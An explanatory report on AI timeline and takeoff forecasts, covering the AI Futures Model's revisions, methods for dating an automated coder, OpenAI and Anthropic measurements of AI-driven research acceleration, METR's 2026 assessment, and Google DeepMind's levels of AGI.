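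About two of those years arise because, in the new model, AI speeds up software progress less before the SC arrives. The old model ignored diminishing returns and assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, with β at 0.315 (the value in Lifland's settings), a permanent doubling of research effort eventually puts software about nine times ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and the lead then stops growing. If software would have tripled every year anyway, a ninefold lead is a head start of two years.

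The old model had also overestimated the contribution of AI systems partway between today's and an SC. Half of the correction comes from fixing the interpolation error that titotal found, and the other half from the forecasters' choice of a less optimistic method.

Three other changes added about a year each. The first was a set of new estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow. 80% time horizons had risen more slowly than expected, which accounted for 0.6 years. This comparison did not include a strong result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. Second, the forecasters lowered their projections for the leading company's compute and staff. Third, they added compute for experiments as an input to software progress, which had previously depended only on labour.

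### The taste-only singularity

After AI has taken over all research, further speedups come mainly from better research taste, because the supply of chips for experiments is limited. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste would keep progress accelerating even without new chips or better coding.

The test is a number called b, the length of each doubling of research speed relative to the one before. If b is below 1, the doublings get shorter. It depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and on the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, written here as m:

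$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

Lifland's median settings give 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. Doubling taste then takes about four doublings of effective compute, a 16-fold increase. By that time, ideas have become so much harder to find that the next doubling takes 2.4 times as much research effort. The AI does only twice as much research per month as before, so the next doubling takes 2.4/2, or 1.2, times as long:

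$$b = 2^{0.315/0.248 - 1} \approx 1.2$$

The median case therefore has no taste-only singularity. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast had a b of about 0.7, which the same formula gives if r, the return on research effort, replaces m/β. The forecast used an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, which give b values of 0.64 and 0.78 respectively. Lifland's new settings correspond to an r of only 0.79.

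The table shows the difference this makes if the first doubling of research speed takes six months and nothing else changes.

| Value of b | Second doubling | Time to go 32 times as fast | Time to go about 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 7.2 months | 3.7 years | 13 years |

If b is 0.7, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 20 months here, which is 3.3 times the length of the first doubling (1 divided by 0.3). The limits of intelligence would stop the process before then. The AI Futures Project leaves these limits out when calculating b because they usually make little difference on the way to ASI.

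Lifland's median for b is very uncertain. In 38% of his simulations b was below 1, and in 17% it was below 0.7. The median is also very sensitive to guesses about taste. By August 2026, Lifland had concluded from a forthcoming study by P-Zero Research that taste was improving faster than he had thought. The AI Futures Project reports that he raised his median for the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and for the best researcher's advantage over the median one from 3.7 to 4. If nothing else in the formula changed, this would lower b from 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo's medians are 3 and 4, which by the same calculation give a b of about 0.9, low enough for a taste-only singularity. The two forecasters are on opposite sides of the threshold because they disagree modestly about how fast taste improves, which researchers have only begun to measure.

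The new model's b is larger mostly because it uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range at other skills. This approach is better grounded than the 2025 method, which worked backwards from a guess about the time from SC to SAR.

A b above 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because in the full model the company keeps adding chips and coding still helps a little. Overall, the model gave a 38% chance (the same figure by coincidence) that going from SC to ASI would take no longer than the AI 2027 median of about a year. Extremely slow takeoffs were less likely than in the 2025 forecast, because progress doesn't stall for centuries if the company keeps buying chips.

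Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the model, partly because the forecasters assumed that an AI that improves quickly at coding will also improve quickly at taste. Among simulations that reached an SC in 2027, 35% had a b below the AI 2027 value, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff should be linked this way. If AI arrives late, companies will have built up far more compute by then, and the first methods to work will probably waste a lot of it. Fixing that waste could make a late takeoff extremely fast, which is the effect Bostrom called hardware overhang.

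The model also leaves out AI that designs chips, builds factories or expands the rest of the economy, all of which would speed up takeoff. In December, Lifland therefore raised the chance of going from AC to ASI within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, but the chance of doing it within one year only from 26% to 30%. But the original model also left out a delay, because it applied each software improvement immediately, although a company has to train a new AI to benefit from it. The August version simulates the training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thinks there may be other unnoticed delays like this, so he sets a minimum of six months from AC to TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations.

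### Three ways to date the automated coder

In December 2025, the predicted date for an automated coder (AC) depended on METR's time horizon. The forecasters guessed what 80% horizon an AC would need, then used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that would take. Both steps are uncertain. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

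The shape of the trend matters even more. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model reached an AC in 2029 if successive doublings of the time horizon got easier and in 2034 if they didn't. METR found that changing the parameter that controls this could move the date from 2028 to 2049. titotal's critique had already shown that METR's horizon data can't establish whether doublings are getting easier.

By August 2026 the forecasters preferred to extrapolate the coding speedup, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. The speedup without AI is 1, so they subtract 1 to get the part that AI adds, and they assume that this part grows exponentially.

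Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers were already twice as fast, that the added part of their speed doubled every five months, and that an AC would arrive when they were 20 times as fast. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of AC |
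|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Engineers are now only 1.04 times as fast | 44 | April 2030 |
| Engineers are now 4 times as fast | 13 | September 2027 |
| The added part doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An AC needs a speedup of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The shape of the time horizon curve moves the date more than any of these changes does. But the present speedup is uncertain. A METR study found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4, but Lifland and colleagues suspect that those employees overestimate the benefit.

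The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Staff had estimated a speedup of 1.25 in September 2025, so the amount above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3 in about seven months, doubling every two months. Part of the jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of three and a half months. If staff exaggerated consistently, the growth rate wouldn't change much, but the two surveys aren't directly comparable. The first figure is a median from some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for other researchers who thought progress was slower.

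An AC working alone only has to equal the human staff working alone, but the requirement is 20 because AI doesn't reach human level on every task at once. By the time it can do the hardest coding, it will do most of the rest far faster than people. A company could then have AI do the easier work while its engineers concentrate on the hardest, and together they would produce many times what either could alone. In the full model with Lifland's settings, the speedup at this point is 32. The forecasters think the true figure is a little lower, because companies can also use AI for coding in ways that take more compute than a person's work would justify.

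A commenter on the August update objected that a large speedup doesn't show that AI can work without people. If AI can't contribute to some essential task, the company will always need people for it, however much AI speeds up the other work. This is a good objection to using the speedup as the only evidence. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of tasks AI can do eventually passes 100%, but extrapolating the speedup can't confirm that assumption.

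The remaining method extrapolates revenue. The forecasters relate the leading AI developer's yearly revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and guess how much revenue a company with an AC would have. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August 2026 the index was rising by 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they assumed it would grow five- to sevenfold a year. Linking revenue to capability lets them account for fewer new data centres or faster AI research, which a plain revenue trend would miss. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

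The forecasters gave the most weight to the coding speedup because they are less uncertain about how large a speedup an AC requires. Time horizons are easier to measure, while revenue is the least direct evidence about coding. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is a fairly weak reason for confidence because the methods share most of the model, including its projections for compute and research, and the same people chose the parameters for all of them. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple speedup calculation before he set his parameters for that method.

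METR's reduced model is a more useful check because it drops the time horizon. It has eight parameters instead of 33, and its median date for the automation of 99% of AI research is 2032. Kwa made the cautious assumptions that people always keep some of the work, that their share limits the total speed, and that research taste isn't a separate skill. The speedup is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that AI does, so research can be at most 100 times as fast when f is 99%, before counting extra staff and chips.

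The result depends mostly on how quickly software gets harder to improve and on how much automation each gain in capability brings. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 to 240 million times as much. Most of his simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. He concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His model can't date that milestone directly, because its level of automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. He also based the parameters on educated guesses, in a project that took about 15 hours. But the model shows that the prediction of enormous change by the mid-2030s doesn't depend on the time horizon or on superhuman taste.

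### Forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026

The forecasters treat the model as one source of evidence and adjust its output to get their overall judgement. The table gives their medians, and the first column includes some from January 2026.

| Milestone and forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, Kokotajlo, model output | Late 2029 | | December 2027 |
| AC, Kokotajlo, overall judgement | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
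| AC, Lifland, model output | Late 2030 | | |
| AC, Lifland, overall judgement | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| AC, Halstead, overall judgement | | | January 2029 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo, overall judgement | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | Before early 2029 |
| TED-AI, Lifland, model output | Mid-2036 | | |
| TED-AI, Lifland, overall judgement | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | |

Lifland puts an AC about a year and a half later than the model does, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 timelines model, and in August 2026 he still thought his later date looked more accurate than the model's. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that he puts TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model does because the model leaves out the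 automation of chip production and the wider economy. In his overall judgement, takeoff is therefore much shorter than in the model, with about two and a half years between the AC and TED-AI medians instead of more than five.

Kokotajlo mostly accepts the model's dates. In December his intuition was that an AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he thought the model was more likely to be right, so he kept its median and only widened the range around it. In August he moved the date one month earlier because comparing AI 2027 with real events pointed to mid-2027. His model date is earlier than the simple calculation's May 2028. In the full model, the coding speedup grows faster as an AC gets closer, and AI's contribution to research speeds up the growth of effective compute.

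Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the forecasters had pushed back their 2027 prediction, but some compared the old most likely year with a new median. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the median comes after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which he takes to mean TED-AI, moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. By April 2026 both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, partly because of faster growth in METR's time horizon and the rapid spread of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, had reached yearly revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

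The medians also give little idea of how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The intervals start within months of each other but end up to 40 years apart. Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he reduced its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. These figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. The forecasters hadn't made this assumption clear before August, though some were already making it, so the earlier columns may not be exactly comparable.

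A reader of the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't converging, even though Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. Lifland replied that this was "somewhat concerning", and Kokotajlo agreed. Another reader preferred that the group keep its different opinions rather than feel pressure to agree, at least until one forecaster had clearly done better on near-term questions. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts much earlier, after new estimates suggested that AI was already speeding up research far more than their model had predicted.

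## Stages measured inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside forecasters have to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, while the companies doing the research can try to measure it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements in 2026, and both have milestones of their own. OpenAI has target dates for two kinds of automated researcher. Anthropic's milestone is progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the work.

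### OpenAI's intern and automated researcher

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in autumn 2025 that the company expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher, its second goal, would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, which is research on making AI do what people intend.

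Neither of OpenAI's goals matches a stage in the AI Futures Model. The intern falls well short of an automated coder (AC) because people still direct it. The automated researcher sounds more like a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but OpenAI's definition doesn't require it to match the best humans or to replace them. Neither definition includes a success rate, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has met the first goal.

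OpenAI's data on real tasks helps a little. For its September figures, an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes and grouped the rest by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from 18 November, has newer estimates. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

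| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

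These figures can be roughly compared with METR's time horizon. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two rows of the table, crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the recent pace on METR's own tasks. But the time horizon itself is much shorter than on METR's tasks, where GPT-5 had reached two hours and 17 minutes in 2025, so OpenAI's agents seem to be more than a year behind on real research work. Two points are very few for fitting a curve. The true improvement may also be larger, because researchers now give the agents longer and higher-level tasks than they did in January.

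In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but it falls far short of an AI that a company could leave to work alone.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Writing code was the largest use in January and has kept growing, as have technical help and monitoring. One team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments after attendance fell. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

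None of this measures how much faster AI improves, which is the number a staged model needs. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the tasks AI can't do will take up more and more of the researchers' time.

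### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's milestone concerns that number directly. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research.
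2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A company can cross this threshold long before it has an AC. Crossing it would also be a warning that the later stages might be short. Anthropic had earlier paid too little attention to that possibility. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of large speedups before full automation.

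In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before, because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version.

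The estimate was so close to two that the public wording gave readers too much reassurance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

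### METR's assessment of 5 November 2026

Cotra's view rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's AI for the work.

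Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or three times the old pace wouldn't have surprised them. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to more open-ended work.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

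| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings almost two years' worth of progress. The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row, Brinsa explains, comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty. The index has no natural unit, so an analyst who assumes bigger gaps between the hardest tasks will find faster recent progress. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't rule out that Anthropic has hardly sped up, and the team's confidence in a doubling must come partly from evidence it couldn't publish.

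METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation matters because the threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate in the past. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, doubling that rate might not meet the threshold.

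METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown faster. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

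Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the main parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". So the speedup has come mostly from people working with AI so far.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic withheld this evidence because it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that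 conflict reviewed their work.

METR disclosed these problems itself, and its estimate is close to Anthropic's private one. But the 80% figure, which matters most for the forecasts that followed, is the hardest for outsiders to check.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. The argument starts with software, which has to account for the whole acceleration because training compute hasn't grown any faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. At those rates, software would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate, or 2.7 times as fast with their higher estimate of sixfold for algorithms. Cotra uses two to three times, which allows for some of the acceleration having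 other causes.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and experiment compute are equally important, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. To make software improve two to three times as fast, labour would then have to become four to nine times as productive.

Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. After several months, maintaining the new pace takes still more labour, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which would achieve more than giving everyone a team of ten.

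In October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging but weak, because the staff voted by adding emoji to Slack messages and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on her second step. If compute for experiments were twice as important as labour, labour would have to be eight to 27 times as productive to produce the same software speedup, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

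Counts of code give a similar number but measure something else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two main figures, a doubling of the pace and AI's 80% share of that speedup, to get the 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation for METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

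They put 1.7 at five months ahead of AI 2027, although earlier in the year AI's effect on research had been much further behind the scenario than most other measures. The figure was also far above what their own model had predicted. In August, even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

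| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point adds to AI's speedup of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
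| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. In the second row, the December date is based on the assumption that staff have judged their own speedup correctly over time. The July date is based on the assumption that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, so the entire speedup happened within 12 months.

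The first, third and fourth methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which makes them cautious in one respect. The fourth may still give too early a date, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Most of the methods also start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's data about itself, so their agreement means little if those figures are wrong.

In the last row, the forecasters used the old model but kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. In that case, the part that AI adds grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. This growth is very fast, but slower than in most simulations that match only the November figure.

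All the forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027. This is a very large change for Lifland, who in August expected even an AC, which is easier to build, only in January 2030. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace all of a company's researchers to arrive before March 2028, the date by which OpenAI hopes to have a supervised automated researcher.

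The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. A partial slowdown might not change the dates much. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers shifted compute to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

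### Why the model was wrong

In what they call a highly preliminary analysis, Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's parameters and its structure. They reached no firm conclusion, but one of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is nearly an AC.

In the model, an AI that can do most of the coding helps much less than one that can do all of it, and the supply of chips for experiments limits the benefit of even very fast coding. But the model may understate the value of AI that is nearly an AC if such AI lets researchers try many ideas they would otherwise have skipped, as one researcher told METR.

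The other possibility is that AI already has much better research taste than the forecasters thought. In the typical simulation that matches a speedup of 1.7, AI's taste equals that of the company's median researcher by September 2026. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the model's date for this was May 2030.

The evidence from inside the companies fits the coding explanation better. OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions alone. If AI's research taste is still well below the median researcher's, February 2027 is probably too early, because the simulations behind that date reach the right speedup partly by overestimating AI's taste. The straight-line extrapolation of taste starts from a lower level, which is one reason its dates are several months later.

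### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but this depends on the large assumption that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone. Lifland and colleagues get a date in 2027 from the model because an SAR would have to come before superintelligence. Davidson says METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting earlier automation of research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion after it.

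He divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first link now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. The second has changed little. Compute could still become a bottleneck, and some new algorithms may only work at scales a company can't reach without more chips. The third looks slightly stronger, because some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve.

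Cotra gets a similar date. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. To illustrate with numbers that aren't hers, suppose that two years' worth of progress at the old rate doubled the pace, and that every further two years' worth doubles it again. The next doubling would take about nine months and each later one half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 17 months. But if each doubling required twice as much progress as the last, every doubling would take about 17 months, and going from twice the old rate to 32 times would take almost six years. A single observed doubling isn't enough to tell which pattern is right.

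The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does all the work of building better AI. He treats this as one possible outcome, since the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, the effects could be smaller than expected, or companies could stop. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

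Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already expected something like this. He points out that six weeks earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. How much a forecaster updates therefore depends partly on how much weight they had given to the companies' own statements.

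### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The most serious doubt about METR's assessment is whether AI caused the faster progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of running comments begun in 2024, offers METR a different explanation. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already sped up in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. In this account, each company's rate of progress about doubled once, and Anthropic's doubled later.

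Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, nearly the same increase as METR found at Anthropic. Nobody attributes that earlier change to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. The explanation would also account for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since some of them would have sped up before METR's comparison began. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025.

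METR believes that AI has since become the main cause. But OpenAI's progress stayed at its new, faster rate after 2024 without much help from AI, so continued fast progress at Anthropic isn't enough to show that AI is the main cause there. METR may have had better reasons that readers can't see.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data also fit well with a jump at Claude Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected a jump with no lasting acceleration, but this version has both. If AI caused 80% of the lasting acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

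These objections matter less for the date of an SAR than for what happens afterwards. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gives 2027 whatever caused the recent progress, as long as that progress continues. Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's contribution should conclude that research effort is more productive than they had thought. That is only partly right, because if a new training method caused a one-off increase in the pace, later research may not be equally productive, as an explosion would require.

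OpenAI's figures are another reason for caution about 2027. If the rough 50% horizon from its research tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 15 hours by December 2027. Agents working without help would then complete about half of the tasks that take a person two working days. An SAR by that date would require much faster improvement, including in work such as writing the code that serves models, where the agents still fail three times out of four.

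## Google DeepMind's path from human-level AI to superintelligence

OpenAI's and Anthropic's milestones concern AI that speeds up the companies' own research. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead described stages of general ability, from the chatbots of 2023 to the most intelligent machine possible in theory. They give no dates for the stages.

### The Levels of AGI

*Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well an AI does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, the paper would compare an AI's English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks the AI does that well.

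| Level | Performance | Example of narrow AI | General AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
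| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be ASI) |

A general AI's level is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple code, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics, which has since become one of AI's strengths.

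Like Davidson, they count what AI could do, not how much companies use it, because legal and social obstacles can delay its use. They said an AI should pass a very high share of tasks, though probably less than 100%, but didn't specify the exact share or which tasks to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, begins to fill this gap by listing the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

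Even with a good test, the levels wouldn't help much with forecasting a takeoff. Percentiles stop at 100, so an AI slightly better than the best person and one vastly better would both be at Level 5.

### AGI, ASI and Universal AI

Genewein and colleagues need a scale that continues past that point, because their 2026 report is about what happens after AGI. They define three reference points along a continuum of intelligence.

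In Google DeepMind's path, AGI is AI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with Competent AGI, but Morris and colleagues defined Competent AGI by the median skilled adult. That is a much higher standard in a field like programming, where the median human has no skill. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems, because current AI is already superhuman in many respects and the first AGI will be too.

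ASI is AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every field. To illustrate, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better in a year or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build an ASI to solve the problem for them. The ASI itself could be a collective of millions of copies.

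This leaves a wide gap between the two definitions. AI that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall in that gap, which Genewein and colleagues don't divide further.

Universal AI is the theoretical maximum, which an ASI could approach but never reach. Defining it requires a measure of intelligence that doesn't refer to humans.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also helped write the 2026 report, proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.

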